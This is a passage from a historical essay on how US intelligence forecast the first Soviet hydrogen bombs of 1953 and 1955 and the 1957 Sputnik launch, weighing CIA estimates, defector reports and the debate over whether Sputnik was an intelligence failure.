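After President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, American analysts had to forecast when the Soviet Union would have one. Forecasters had already disagreed about what "having" an atomic bomb meant. The problem was worse for the hydrogen bomb because the name covered weapons of very different power. The Soviets tested one kind in August 1953 and a more powerful one in November 1955, and Americans argued for decades about which one counted as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb.

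### "No evidence" in June 1953

The United States tested its first thermonuclear device, Mike, on 1 November 1952. By 26 November, officials had a draft of the CIA's *NIE-64 (Part I) Supplement* (1952). In what seems to be a passage from this draft, CIA analysts thought it "unlikely" that the Soviets could develop and produce a thermonuclear weapon by mid-1953, but thought advanced research and field tests of thermonuclear reactions were possible by mid-1954.

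The agencies approved a fuller estimate, NIE-65, on 9 June 1953, and the CIA (1953) published it a week later. The estimators made several judgments, with different degrees of confidence:

- They had "no evidence" that the Soviets were developing thermonuclear weapons.
- Field tests of thermonuclear reactions, based on what Klaus Fuchs had told the Soviets, "may take place by mid-1953".
- A test of a full-scale device on the same basis was "very unlikely" before mid-1954.
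- Tests based on independent and more advanced Soviet research were possible by mid-1954, or earlier if the Soviets had learned of American work through espionage.

Fuchs was a natural starting point. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) recounts that he had attended a secret conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 that reviewed the American designs of the time. But the list included so many possibilities that hardly any Soviet test in the following year could have proved the estimators wrong.

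Their weakest judgment was about evidence. *The Race Accelerates*, Goncharov's history based on Soviet archives, reports that the Soviet government ordered a thermonuclear bomb on 26 February 1950. The government planned to test a model in June 1952 and later moved the date to March 1953. On 15 June 1953, the day before the CIA published NIE-65, the physicists Igor Tamm, Andrei Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich signed the final report on the device. They expected a yield of 200 to 400 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT).

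The American estimators came close to the bomb's actual size without knowing that it existed. In a passage on the atomic stockpile, they wrote that the Soviets could probably build weapons of 200 to 500 kilotons, but their stockpile figures assumed bombs of only 30 to 100 kilotons.

### Malenkov's claim and the August test

On 8 August 1953 Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, declared that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The Soviets had not yet tested one. Four days later they exploded a device, which the Americans called Joe-4, on a tower at Semipalatinsk. Its yield was about 400 kilotons, some 20 times that of Joe-1.

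Malenkov's claim was therefore four days premature, if having a bomb means having tested it. In 1947, Foreign Minister Molotov had hinted that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb almost two years before it tested one, so American analysts had some reason to discount such statements.

The Americans again collected radioactive debris, and the Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe, studied it. The panel concluded that fusion had supplied no more than 20 percent of the explosion's power and that the device was not a "true" hydrogen bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014).

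The August device was a one-stage weapon, in which the fission and fusion materials exploded as a single unit. Soviet designers spent much of the next two years learning that they could not make such a bomb much more powerful. Mike had a separate second stage of fusion fuel and no such limit. It yielded about 25 times as much as the Soviet device.

President Eisenhower received a more alarming summary from Lewis Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had been a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb in 1949. On 17 September, in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, Strauss (1953) wrote that the evidence was incomplete but that the Soviets were making substantial progress on hydrogen weapons. This did not contradict the Bethe panel, which had classified one explosion, because Strauss was describing where the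 program was going.

### The estimates of February 1954

On 16 February 1954 the agencies approved two estimates that took account of the August test. The more technical one, the CIA's *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957* (1954), judged in its summary that the Soviets could build weapons of up to about one megaton, or a million tons of TNT. It also judged that fusion had apparently boosted the fission explosions without "directly contributing substantially" to the yield, which was close to the Bethe panel's reading.

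One megaton was two and a half times the yield that the Soviets had measured in August. The estimators may have overestimated the explosion, or they may have expected the Soviets to improve the design. As an illustration, they calculated that the Soviets could have had 12 such weapons at the end of 1953 and could have 80 by mid-1957. The calculation depended on Soviet production of uranium-235, and the estimators warned that they had too little evidence about it.

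The estimators had also become more respectful of Soviet science. They now wrote that Soviet scientists had done their own research with "a high degree of competence", although espionage and German help had contributed a good deal. They added that Soviet practice differed in several instances from American, British or Canadian practice. This was a useful correction to mirror-imaging, since it gave readers reason not to assume that the Soviets would repeat the American sequence of designs.

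The other estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US Through 1957* (1954), said that Soviet work on bombs of more than one megaton "possibly could result in a prototype weapon by 1957". It calculated that if fusion supplied most of the energy, some of the bombs in the Soviet stockpile could become about five times as powerful without extra uranium or plutonium. It judged it improbable that the Soviets would convert many bombs this way before the end of 1957.

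Soviet designers could not have given a much better forecast that month, because they did not yet know how to build a two-stage bomb. In November 1953 the government had ordered a more powerful one-stage bomb, which Sakharov had proposed after the August success. Goncharov calls the proposal imprudent. The designers soon realized the design held little promise, but the order stood, and the work took up their time until July 1955. In January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sketched a two-stage bomb but doubted it would work. They and their colleagues found a workable principle only in March and April.

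An American agent in the Soviet laboratory could therefore have sent Washington an accurate but misleading report at the end of 1953, saying that the Soviet government had ordered a large one-stage bomb, which was never tested. Sherman Kent later put future Soviet weapons among the things that nobody knows yet, and the two-stage bomb fits that description.

### The bomb of November 1955

On 22 November 1955 a Soviet aircraft dropped a two-stage bomb at Semipalatinsk, and it exploded with a force of 1.6 megatons. The test came about 20 months after the designers had found the principle and at least 13 months before the year by which American estimators had thought a prototype possible. Strauss announced the next day that it was the largest Soviet explosion so far, in the megaton range. Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, said a few days later that it involved an important new achievement.

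Goncharov reports that the designers cut the test's yield by about half, replacing some of the fusion fuel with inert material to protect people living nearby. An American analyst who judged the bomb by its yield alone would have underestimated the full design.

In March 1956, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* estimated that the Soviets could already have bombs of up to a few megatons. It judged that they had not begun producing bombs of more than one megaton before late 1955, so they could have only a few. With straightforward development, they could have bombs of "10 megatons or more" by mid-1959. High-yield warheads for ballistic missiles would probably follow in 1959 or 1960.

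The paper's main section on nuclear weapons gave these judgments in kilotons and megatons and did not identify which bombs were hydrogen bombs. That was sensible, since the paper was about what Soviet bombers could do to the United States, and a yield and a date were more useful to an air defense planner than the type of bomb.

### Nine months or three years

People who did use the label could reach very different conclusions about how far the Soviets were behind. The answer depends on which American event they compare with which Soviet one:

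| What counts as having it | United States | Soviet Union | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test explosion that includes fusion | Spring 1951 | 12 August 1953 | Soviets over two years behind |
| The first test widely called a hydrogen bomb | 1 November 1952 | 12 August 1953 | Soviets nine months behind |
| A thermonuclear weapon an aircraft could carry | 1 March 1954 | 12 August 1953 | Soviets six months ahead |
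| A two-stage explosion | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | Soviets three years behind |
| A two-stage weapon an aircraft could carry | 1 March 1954 | 22 November 1955 | Soviets almost 21 months behind |

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Bravo in the Pacific, with a yield of 15 megatons. Its design could easily be adapted for delivery by aircraft, whereas Mike was an experimental installation and not a usable weapon. The Soviets had built their August 1953 device in the form of a bomb, although they tested it on a tower. Goncharov calls this device the first prototype of a thermonuclear weapon, which is correct if a weapon has to be deliverable.

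The nine-month figure lasted longest. The Wilson Center quotes CIA historians who wrote that the Soviet test came "a scant nine months" after the American one. In 1990, *Sakharov's H-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, still disputed the conventional wisdom that the gap had been barely ten months.

A short gap between the American and Soviet hydrogen bombs suited those who had wanted a crash program. If the Soviets were only nine months behind, Truman had acted just in time, and the scientists who had advised against an all-out effort had nearly caused the country to lose its lead. Robert Oppenheimer, who had chaired those advisers, lost his security clearance in 1954. At his hearing, critics also cited his opposition to the early date of the Mike test as evidence that he was a security risk.

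A three-year gap suited Oppenheimer's defenders, whose case York set out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. He showed that the August 1953 device was not a superbomb, the term then used for a weapon like Mike. It was probably no more powerful than the 500-kiloton pure fission bomb the United States had tested in November 1952. The August test had therefore at most brought the Soviets level with the United States in large bombs of the ordinary kind.

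York then asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the advisers' advice and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway. In the case he thought most probable, the Soviets would not have tested a two-stage bomb until 1957 or 1958, after the Americans had tested theirs. In the worst plausible case, the Soviets would have tested one in November 1955, as they actually did, and the Americans would have tested theirs between September 1955 and April 1956. He argued that a few months either way would not have mattered, because it takes years to build up a stockpile and the United States could produce bombs faster.

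York's chronology is much better supported than his alternative histories. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development*, a research note by the historian David Holloway, presented newly declassified data on Soviet tests that supported York's account of the August device. The alternative histories depend on a guess that the Soviets would have worked more slowly without American tests to spur them. York also considered mainly the military balance. A Soviet hydrogen bomb in a world without an American one might have frightened allies and voters even if the United States could have destroyed the Soviet Union with fission bombs.

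York and Holloway also examined whether the American decision had pushed the Soviets into building the bomb. According to the abstract of Holloway's research note, Soviet writers did not cite Truman's order as a stimulus, and the Soviets responded to internal pressures as well as to American actions. Goncharov found that within four days of Truman's order, a Soviet committee discussed speeding up work on the hydrogen bomb. The timing suggests a reaction, but Zeldovich had been leading a group on the problem since 1946.

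### Returning Germans, defectors and a witness

The Americans could use debris to study only bombs that had already exploded. To learn about the program itself, the British and Americans turned to people who had worked in it. In the late 1940s they had started Operation DRAGON to identify the German scientists working on the Soviet nuclear program and find out when they would return. A related effort, DRAGON RETURN, secretly encouraged defection among those who went home to East Germany.

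Before releasing the Germans who had worked on their nuclear program, mostly in 1954 and 1955, the Soviets kept them in routine factory jobs for several years so that their knowledge would go out of date. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) introduces the CIA's debriefing reports, which concluded that the Germans had greatly accelerated Soviet work on uranium metal, reactors and the separation of uranium-235.

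But the Germans had not worked directly on weapons, and by 1951 the Soviets were increasingly keeping them out of the main work at the reactor institute in Obninsk. Their accounts could help analysts estimate how much bomb material the Soviets were making, which was one of the worst gaps in the February 1954 estimate, but not when a two-stage bomb would be ready.

Some of the Germans would not talk. In 1957 American nuclear experts and a naval intelligence official had dinner in Amsterdam with Heinz Barwich, who had won a Stalin Prize for his work on uranium separation. Barwich, who defected seven years later, said he had promised the Soviets to keep his knowledge secret, and his hosts had to change the subject to relieve the tension.

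Defectors provided some information about other parts of the program. A Hungarian officer who fled in 1956 had seen two secret Soviet films of atomic tests, in which troops in gas masks advanced toward the explosion site. When someone at the showing asked when the Hungarian army would get atomic weapons, the Soviet officer in charge answered, "In due time."

A man who had worked at a soda plant in Kazakhstan gave the most vivid account of a thermonuclear test. In late 1955 he felt the pressure change in his ears, saw buildings sway, and then saw the top of a huge fireball on the horizon. He later heard that several people had died. He dated the explosion to 8 December, but a State Department official wrote in the margin that the United States knew of no test on that day. Burr concludes that the man probably saw the test of 22 November.

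The CIA recorded this interview in 1957, more than a year after its estimators had put the yield of the same bomb at 1.6 megatons. The official could also spot the witness's error because he had a list of detected tests to check the account against. Human sources added to the technical record in this case, but the analysts needed that record to judge their accounts.

### Where the Soviet design came from

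In a secret history of the American program written in May 1952, Bethe argued that the Soviets were unlikely to invent a two-stage bomb. He wrote that the Americans had found their design through a series of accidents, and that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had taken a similar course. Within two years the Soviets had come up with a two-stage design, and Americans looked for an explanation.

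Espionage was the popular explanation for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and Fuchs was the obvious suspect. Hirsch and Mathews used Bethe's history to show that Fuchs knew only the designs of 1946. By the end of 1950, American calculations had shown that every important assumption behind those designs was wrong. Bethe even thought Americans could be happy if the Soviets followed the designs, because the Soviets would waste their effort.

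The Soviet archives largely support this conclusion, although they complicate the details. Soviet physicists worked on a design related to the American one of 1946 until they abandoned it around the start of 1954. Fuchs had also given Soviet intelligence a more promising idea in 1948, but the designers did not recognize its importance. According to Goncharov, they treated it as a backup because it was complicated, and never analyzed it.

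Hirsch and Mathews argued that the secret may instead have leaked through the debris from Mike, which could have shown Soviet chemists how the bomb worked. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush had feared this in 1952 and wanted to postpone the test. Bethe said in an interview that the debris could "definitely" have helped, and that the Soviets would have needed about three years to use it. Hirsch and Mathews also found that British scientists learned the principle from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had shared with them. If the Soviets had done the same with Mike, the people who insisted on an early test would have given away the secret.

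Soviet scientists had the skill to analyze debris, but they seem to have started too late. They caught traces from Mike only in March 1953, four months after the explosion, and the traces were very weak. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, a secret report by Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955), describes the first comprehensive Soviet study of American debris, which they carried out between March and June 1954.

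Even the 1954 study was difficult. Soviet aircraft flew 390,000 kilometers over the Soviet Union and China and found far less radioactivity than the scientists had expected. The scientists established that the American bombs were thermonuclear, but concluded that three of them were similar to the Soviet device of August 1953, although the American bombs, unlike the Soviet device, had two stages. They would hardly have drawn that comparison if they had learned the two-stage principle from the debris.

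According to *Soviet scientists speak out* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1993), Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, and his colleague Yuri Smirnov rejected Western claims about the hydrogen bomb in a lecture at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. They had an obvious interest in claiming the credit. The 1955 report carries more weight because it was a secret report to the Soviet government, though one laboratory's report cannot rule out every kind of leak.

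The Americans probably helped most by showing that a much larger bomb was possible. Los Alamos scientists had made much the same point about the atomic bomb in 1945. Goncharov writes that Soviet designers renewed their search in March 1954 because of accounts of the Bravo test. They already had good reason to think that neither of their existing approaches could produce such an explosion, so they concentrated on a two-stage design and soon found the solution.

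### Who was surprised

The Wilson Center article describes the United States as shocked by the timing of the August 1953 test. NIE-65, issued two months earlier, had stated that the Soviets might test thermonuclear reactions by about that time, so its readers should not have been shocked. But it also stated that there was no evidence of a Soviet thermonuclear weapon, and a reader who remembered only that would have been surprised by the test. The estimators knew little about the Soviet program, but they allowed for this better than their predecessors had in 1949.

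The test of November 1955 was more of a technological surprise for the specialists. It showed that the Soviets had a weapon that American estimators had called only possible by 1957. This error was much smaller than the one in the estimated most likely date for Joe-1. It probably did little harm to plans, because the estimators had expected few such bombs in the Soviet stockpile before the end of 1957, and production had barely begun.

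The American Bravo test in the spring of 1954 surprised Soviet designers in turn. They had already tested what they considered a hydrogen bomb, and their government had announced that the American monopoly was over. Bravo exploded with almost 40 times the power of their device, and they realized that the Americans had a kind of bomb they did not yet know how to build.

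## Sputnik: expected by intelligence, a shock to the public

American intelligence anticipated a Soviet satellite much more clearly than it had any of the Soviet bombs. Soviet officials had publicly said they would launch one, and the CIA had told President Eisenhower and his advisers that the Soviets could do so in 1957. When Sputnik reached orbit on 4 October, journalists and members of Congress still accused the agency of failing to foresee it.

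Both countries had promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, an earth science research program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958 and involved nearly 70 countries. At a meeting in Rome in October 1954, the program's organizers asked governments to consider launching small satellites. The White House announced an American satellite at the end of July 1955, and the Soviets made a similar announcement soon after.

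### The warning record

Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, trace what the CIA forecast and when. The main judgments were these:

| Date | Who made the judgment | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 1954 | Richard Bissell, an assistant to the CIA's director | A small satellite was "almost certainly feasible" within three years, and the two countries were about equally capable |
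| 20 December 1955 | The agencies, in NIE 11-12-55 | The Soviets could orbit a satellite with few instruments by 1958 |
| January 1956 | The CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence (OSI) | Late 1956 or early 1957, if the Soviets spared no cost or effort |
| 6 October 1956 | Herbert Scoville, head of OSI | The Soviets could orbit a small satellite in early 1957 |
| 12 March 1957 | The agencies, in NIE 11-5-57 | The Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957 |
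| 5 and 11 April 1957 | CIA analysts | The Soviets were preparing to launch either an ICBM or a satellite |
| 5 July 1957 | Allen Dulles, Director of Central Intelligence | There was too little evidence to say when a launch was probable |
| 30 September 1957 | A CIA report on a conference | A Soviet scientist said the satellite was still undergoing tests |

Bissell's forecast was the earliest and was almost exactly right, since Sputnik flew three years and ten days later. But his point was that either country could launch a satellite, not that the Soviet Union would, and he wanted the United States to go first.

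In their January 1956 revision, OSI's analysts thought the Soviets could bring the date forward by a year or more if they cared enough about the psychological advantage of being first. That April, Scoville added that the Soviets had all the knowledge and basic components they needed. This was too generous, because the Soviet ICBM, which also launched Sputnik, did not complete a long flight until 21 August 1957. The Soviets could hardly have orbited anything at the start of that year. The agencies' wording in March 1957, which allowed for the whole year, was safer and turned out to be correct.

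Much of the evidence came from statements by Soviet scientists, who contradicted one another. The CIA's *Additional Information for DCI Briefing of NSC on Earth Satellite Vehicles* (1956), a list that staff compiled for Dulles, includes a claim in a Soviet trade union newspaper that a launch would be possible in 1956. It also includes a remark by Leonid Sedov, whom the Americans took to be the program's leading scientist, that the Soviets might not have a satellite ready during the Geophysical Year. The two statements were about a month apart. CIA staff could not tell whether Sedov was admitting difficulties or trying to persuade the Americans to slow down.

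Analysts also read too much into some remarks. Asked at a conference whether they would announce the launch date, Soviet delegates replied that American radar would spot the satellite within minutes. A CIA analyst took this as the first sign that the launch would come from Kapustin Yar, a missile range that the Americans watched by radar. But Sputnik took off from Tyuratam, a newer range in Kazakhstan.

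In April 1957 analysts learned that the Soviets seemed to be preparing for a launch, but they could not tell whether it would be a missile test or a satellite launch because the Soviets were using the same rocket for both. On 10 May Dulles told Eisenhower that U-2 flights had found evidence of missile activity at Tyuratam, and analysts in one CIA office connected this activity with a satellite.

The CIA later said that OSI had reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent, but the documents from that summer are more cautious. On 27 June the agency's weekly summary carried an article titled "Soviet Preparations for Early Launching of an Earth Satellite", but it warned against treating Soviet statements as definite. On 5 July Dulles wrote to Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, that information about the timing was "very sketchy". He mentioned 17 September, the centenary of the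 birth of a founder of Soviet rocketry, as a possible date and gave reasons to doubt it.

In mid-July the CIA circulated a better clue, a report that a Soviet scientist had told a colleague the launch would come in September or October. But the report of 30 September, which came from a scientific conference in Washington, suggested otherwise. The Soviets launched Sputnik on the conference's last day, a few hours after Scoville had remarked that an announcement at any time would not surprise the CIA.

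### Why the United States was not first

American satellite policy dated from NSC 5520, a National Security Council paper drafted in May 1955. It proposed launching a small scientific satellite by 1958, as part of the International Geophysical Year, without materially delaying major defense programs. The paper estimated that a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds would be possible with existing rocket parts.

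They also wanted to establish what they called "Freedom of Space". An aircraft that enters a country's airspace without permission violates its sovereignty, but nobody had settled whether the same rule applied to a satellite, which cannot avoid passing over other countries. If governments accepted a scientific satellite overhead, they would find it harder to object later to one that took photographs. The drafters therefore warned against any arrangement implying that a country had to consent before a satellite passed over it. Historians still disagree about how much this motive mattered compared with the scientific one.

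In the fall of 1955 the administration chose Vanguard, a rocket proposed by the Navy's research laboratory, over the Army's existing Redstone missile. Vanguard could carry better instruments, and it was an unclassified project with less obvious connections to weapons. But engineers had yet to finish two of its stages, and it would not be ready before 1958, about a year later than the Army's rocket.

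This choice made sense if the purpose was research and the government was in no hurry. Karl Weber, who later wrote a history of OSI for the CIA, was exasperated that officials had treated time as "a secondary factor", and he called Vanguard a program to "reinvent the wheel". Vanguard also turned out to be expensive. The scientists budgeted $9.7 million for about ten satellites and their rockets, according to the U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year's *Summary Minutes of the Eighth Meeting* (1955). NSC 5520 raised the figure to about $20 million, and by April 1957 officials expected to spend $110 million.

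The Army's rocket eventually launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958, about six weeks before Vanguard succeeded. Eisenhower had by then accepted that his policy had kept the United States from being first. In his *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts* of 9 October 1957, he said that merging the satellite with military programs could have produced an American satellite "before now", but would have harmed science and the missile program.

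### A cost that officials had in writing

Eisenhower's advisers had warned him repeatedly that the United States would lose prestige if the Soviets launched a satellite first. Bissell had raised this risk in 1954. NSC 5520 stated that the first country to launch a satellite would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits". It also warned that other countries would connect a satellite with ICBMs, and that this might weaken their will to resist communist threats, especially if the Soviets launched first. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, wrote in an attached memorandum that the prestige at stake "makes this a race that we cannot afford to lose."

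The CIA kept pressing the issue. On 10 April 1956 Scoville sent Dulles three memorandums about satellites, one of them warning of "serious damage" to American scientific prestige if the Soviets launched first. The council discussed the program the next month. Eisenhower said that he had never been notably enthusiastic about it but that the country could not back out, and he put off a decision on building more satellites.

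A year later, on 10 May, Eisenhower complained about the cost of the satellite's instruments, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 322d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). He said national prestige depended on getting a satellite into orbit and not on what it carried, and he was annoyed that scientists were "gold-plating" it before anyone had shown it would fly. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, said the program had "too many promoters and no bankers." Dulles warned that if the United States gave up and the Soviets succeeded, they would gain a propaganda weapon.

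Eisenhower had therefore identified the main weakness of his program five months before Sputnik. A simple satellite launched early would have served American prestige better than a sophisticated one launched late. But he asked the council whether to continue Vanguard at its existing scale, and he does not seem to have reconsidered the Army's rocket. He also concluded from the experience that the country should avoid "any bragging" until it had succeeded.

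Eisenhower had reasons not to race the Soviet Union to launch a satellite. The missile program had priority for engineers and money, and a Soviet satellite could do the United States no direct harm. He had also considered the psychological effect of a Soviet launch and judged it small. On 9 October, after Sputnik had gone up, he said that officials had mentioned the psychological advantage more than once, but that it "didn't seem to be a reason" to grow hysterical.

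### The public reaction

Americans could hear Sputnik's beeping on the radio, and the Eisenhower Library describes widespread fear that a country able to launch a satellite could also hit the United States with nuclear missiles. The Soviets encouraged the connection. They had announced a successful ICBM test in late August and had recently exploded a large hydrogen bomb in the Arctic. Dulles told the National Security Council (1957) on 10 October that the three events formed a "trilogy of propaganda moves".

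It is less certain how frightened ordinary people were. According to a NASA history of the agency's origins, some Americans went outside to look for the satellite while others stayed in to watch the first episode of the television comedy *Leave It to Beaver*. Some historians think that most people never panicked and that most of the alarm came from politicians and the press.

Politicians were loud in their criticism. Senator Stuart Symington, who had long argued that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, called for a special session of Congress and a "missile czar". Senator Lyndon Johnson mocked Eisenhower's claim that the American satellite would be better, suggesting that it might have chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers. Representative William Minshall, a Republican like Eisenhower, said the CIA had been "asleep at the switch".

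At first, officials worried more about foreign governments' reactions than about Congress's. Christian Herter, the acting Secretary of State, told the council that early reactions were "pretty somber". Even good allies wanted assurance that the Soviets had not overtaken the United States, and neutral countries were congratulating themselves on their neutrality. Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) quotes a White House report of 16 October that described officials in Iran, then a friendly country, as showing "uneasy embarrassment" when they discussed Sputnik with Americans. The report offered the consolation that the satellite most impressed the least sophisticated people.

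The administration then made things worse by ignoring the president's advice not to brag. It announced when it would try to launch the first Vanguard test satellite, then had to postpone the launch in front of the press. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 347th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) shows Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, the CIA director's brother, pleading on 5 December for no more announcements until a satellite was in orbit. The rocket exploded on its launch pad the next day.

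### What Eisenhower could not say

Eisenhower met 245 reporters on 9 October. The first question was what he intended to do about the satellite and the Soviet ICBM. He said that the American program had never been a race, called Sputnik "one small ball in the air" and said it did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota".

The last remark sounded complacent, and reporters and politicians often repeated it without the rest of the sentence. In the transcript of *The President's News Conference* (1957), Eisenhower went on to say that the launch proved that Soviet scientists had a very powerful rocket, "and that is important." He also said that a missile was of little use in war unless it was accurate, and that nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how accurate this one was.

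Eisenhower's best evidence was secret. U-2 photographs of Soviet missile sites suggested that the Soviets were not far ahead in developing an ICBM, but he could not cite them without admitting that American planes had been crossing the Soviet border. In November Allen Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph the sites, but Eisenhower refused. James Killian, who soon became his science adviser, later wrote that secrecy about American missiles had also left the president open to criticism. At the council meeting on 10 October, an aide suggested that the government might have announced its successful launch of a missile with a range of 3,500 miles.

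Eisenhower could not explain the policy of freedom of space either. When a reporter asked him whether satellites would be important for watching other countries, he replied that this was "a long ways off", although American officials were already planning reconnaissance satellites. The next day, Quarles told the council that the Soviets had been "very helpful", because their satellite had flown over practically every country on earth and none had protested. The administration had wanted its own satellite partly to set this precedent, but Eisenhower could hardly present the Soviet flight as a benefit in public. Nothing in the minutes suggests that anyone had planned to let the Soviets set the precedent.

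Eisenhower was also vague about what he had known. Ryan and Keeley write that, apart from mentioning the Soviet presence at the Rome meeting, he did not allude to any foreknowledge. The transcript shows that a reporter asked him directly whether he had known a launch was imminent. "Not imminent," he answered, adding that various people had been telling him for months that the Soviets were working on a satellite, though he did not know whether anyone had told him officially. Dulles had briefed the council on the subject in January. Eisenhower may have forgotten or been protecting the CIA, but he gave the agency's critics no reason to think it had done its job.

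His response was also measured. Time's *The Race to Come* reported that he ordered an urgent review of the missile program but planned no "dollars-be-damned" crash effort. He told the council that officials who had to face Congress should say that the country had a good plan and would stick to it.

### Was it an intelligence failure?

Ryan and Keeley conclude that Sputnik was not an intelligence failure. The CIA gave President Eisenhower accurate strategic warning, he understood it, and he decided that it would not matter much if the Soviets launched a satellite first. General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's former staff secretary, supported this view in a 2000 interview, recalling that the president said he had been worrying about a Soviet satellite for three years or more. A memory more than 40 years old is weak evidence by itself, but the records of briefings and council meetings are consistent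 with it.

The CIA was less satisfied at the time. In May 1958, staff reviewing their estimates on the Soviet Union admitted that they had been "very proud of ourselves" after Sputnik. "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite," they wrote. They had estimated that the Soviets would be able to launch one in 1957, and the Soviets happened to do so that year. The estimate would have been just as true if the Soviets had waited until 1958.

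This self-criticism is a little too harsh. The agencies had also written in March 1957 that the Soviets would "probably make a major effort" to be first. The Americans had announced that they would launch during the Geophysical Year, and Vanguard's instrumented satellites were not due until 1958. A reader who combined these facts would have expected a Soviet launch in 1957 or soon afterwards. The estimators supplied most of the reasoning for this conclusion but did not state it.

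A more serious objection is that the forecast had little evidence behind it. According to a history of OSI, a post-mortem on the March 1957 estimate found that it rested "more on educated guesses than on hard facts". In 1961 Scoville told CIA trainees that Sputnik was a case "where we guessed right, but still did not succeed". He thought policymakers would have taken the warning more seriously if it had contained more facts. The analysts who predicted the first Soviet atomic bomb had also been guessing, though they had more data about uranium than OSI had about satellites. Being right about Sputnik does not show that the CIA's methods had improved much. It helped that the Soviets talked openly about their satellite and that the analysts began by assuming the two countries were about equal.

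Eloise Page, a CIA officer in a unit that collected scientific intelligence, remembered having far better information. In an interview years later, she said that "we had everything there was to know about the Sputnik" by May 1957, including a launch date between 20 September and 4 October. By her account, Colonel Jack White, who headed an interagency committee on scientific intelligence, refused to circulate the material because it came from the Soviets and he did not believe them. When she told him in July that the CIA would have an intelligence failure if he withheld it, he said he did not care. She bet him a case of champagne that the launch would happen, and recalled finding her office full of champagne the following Monday.

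The surviving reports do not support all of Page's account. Ryan and Keeley found no report that precise from as early as May, and the first one they located that mentions September or October dates from July. But OSI did commend Page's unit in a letter that called its information "essential and indispensable". If she was broadly right, the CIA had something close to tactical warning and failed to pass it on. White had reason to be cautious, since Soviet leaders had twice spoken as if they had bombs that they had not yet tested, but he could have circulated the reports with a warning about their source.

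Ryan and Keeley's ties to the CIA are another reason for caution. Ryan was a CIA analyst and Keeley belonged to the agency's History Staff, and they published their article in the agency's own journal as the CIA released a set of documents on Sputnik. Vince Houghton, the historian who collected early forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb, told Code and Dagger that he was somewhat skeptical because such publications are sometimes meant to protect the agency that issues them. He did not dispute any particular document. Ryan and Keeley's account is more credible because they also print the post-mortem, Scoville's complaint and Page's story, none of which flatters the CIA.

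Whether the CIA failed depends on what anyone could reasonably have expected of it. It gave good strategic warning but no usable tactical warning, and for Sputnik the strategic warning mattered much more. Eisenhower had two years' notice, which was enough time to switch to the Army's rocket. Tactical warning a few days before the launch would not have let the United States launch first, though the White House could have used it to prepare a better public statement.

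### Who was surprised, and by what

The launch itself did not surprise Eisenhower, Dulles or OSI. Dulles told the council so on 10 October. According to the minutes, he supported this by saying that the agencies had estimated the previous November that the Soviets could launch a satellite "any time after November 1957", which would have made Sputnik at least a month early. This account also conflicts with the March 1957 estimate and Scoville's October 1956 memorandum, so either Dulles or the note-taker probably confused the dates.

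Sputnik's weight did surprise the specialists. The satellite weighed 184 pounds, at least 18 times as much as those American officials had considered in 1955. Eisenhower told reporters that the figure, if true, had "astonished our scientists". He passed on to the council a suggestion that someone had misplaced a decimal point, but nobody there seemed inclined to doubt the number. The weight was the militarily important part of the news because it implied a more powerful rocket. Quarles told the council that Soviet skill in long-range rocketry was "even more advanced" than the Americans had believed. The Defense Department, then, had expected the satellite, but the rocket was a small technological surprise.

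Most members of Congress had received no warning. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the CIA had kept senior members "completely informed". When CIA staff checked their records in January 1958, they found that the agency had given two committees eight briefings on Soviet missiles in 1956 and 1957, but none of the briefing records mentioned the satellite estimate. Russell may have learned of it in a private conversation, but Minshall had good reason to feel that nobody had told him.

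The public had even less information. Soviet scientists had discussed their plans openly, and newspapers had reported some of what they said, but few Americans knew how advanced either country's rockets were. Many had also assumed that the United States led in technology, so the launch contradicted their beliefs about both countries.

According to NASA, the extent of public concern surprised the Eisenhower administration, and four days passed before John Foster Dulles sent the White House a draft statement meant to reassure people. Officials had been warned about this reaction more often than about any of the other surprises of that October. Houghton suggests that Eisenhower's grasp of the larger picture may have "ironically blinded him" to how the launch would look to people who did not share it.

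## Overestimation and bluff: Soviet missiles after Sputnik

American analysts had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to come years later than it did. After Sputnik they made the opposite mistake and credited the Soviet Union with intercontinental missiles it did not have. In February 1960 most of the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961, but it had only four launchers by then.

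Politicians and journalists called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did what he could to encourage the idea. But the Americans produced most of the estimates themselves, and they had already made a similar mistake about Soviet bombers.

### The bomber gap

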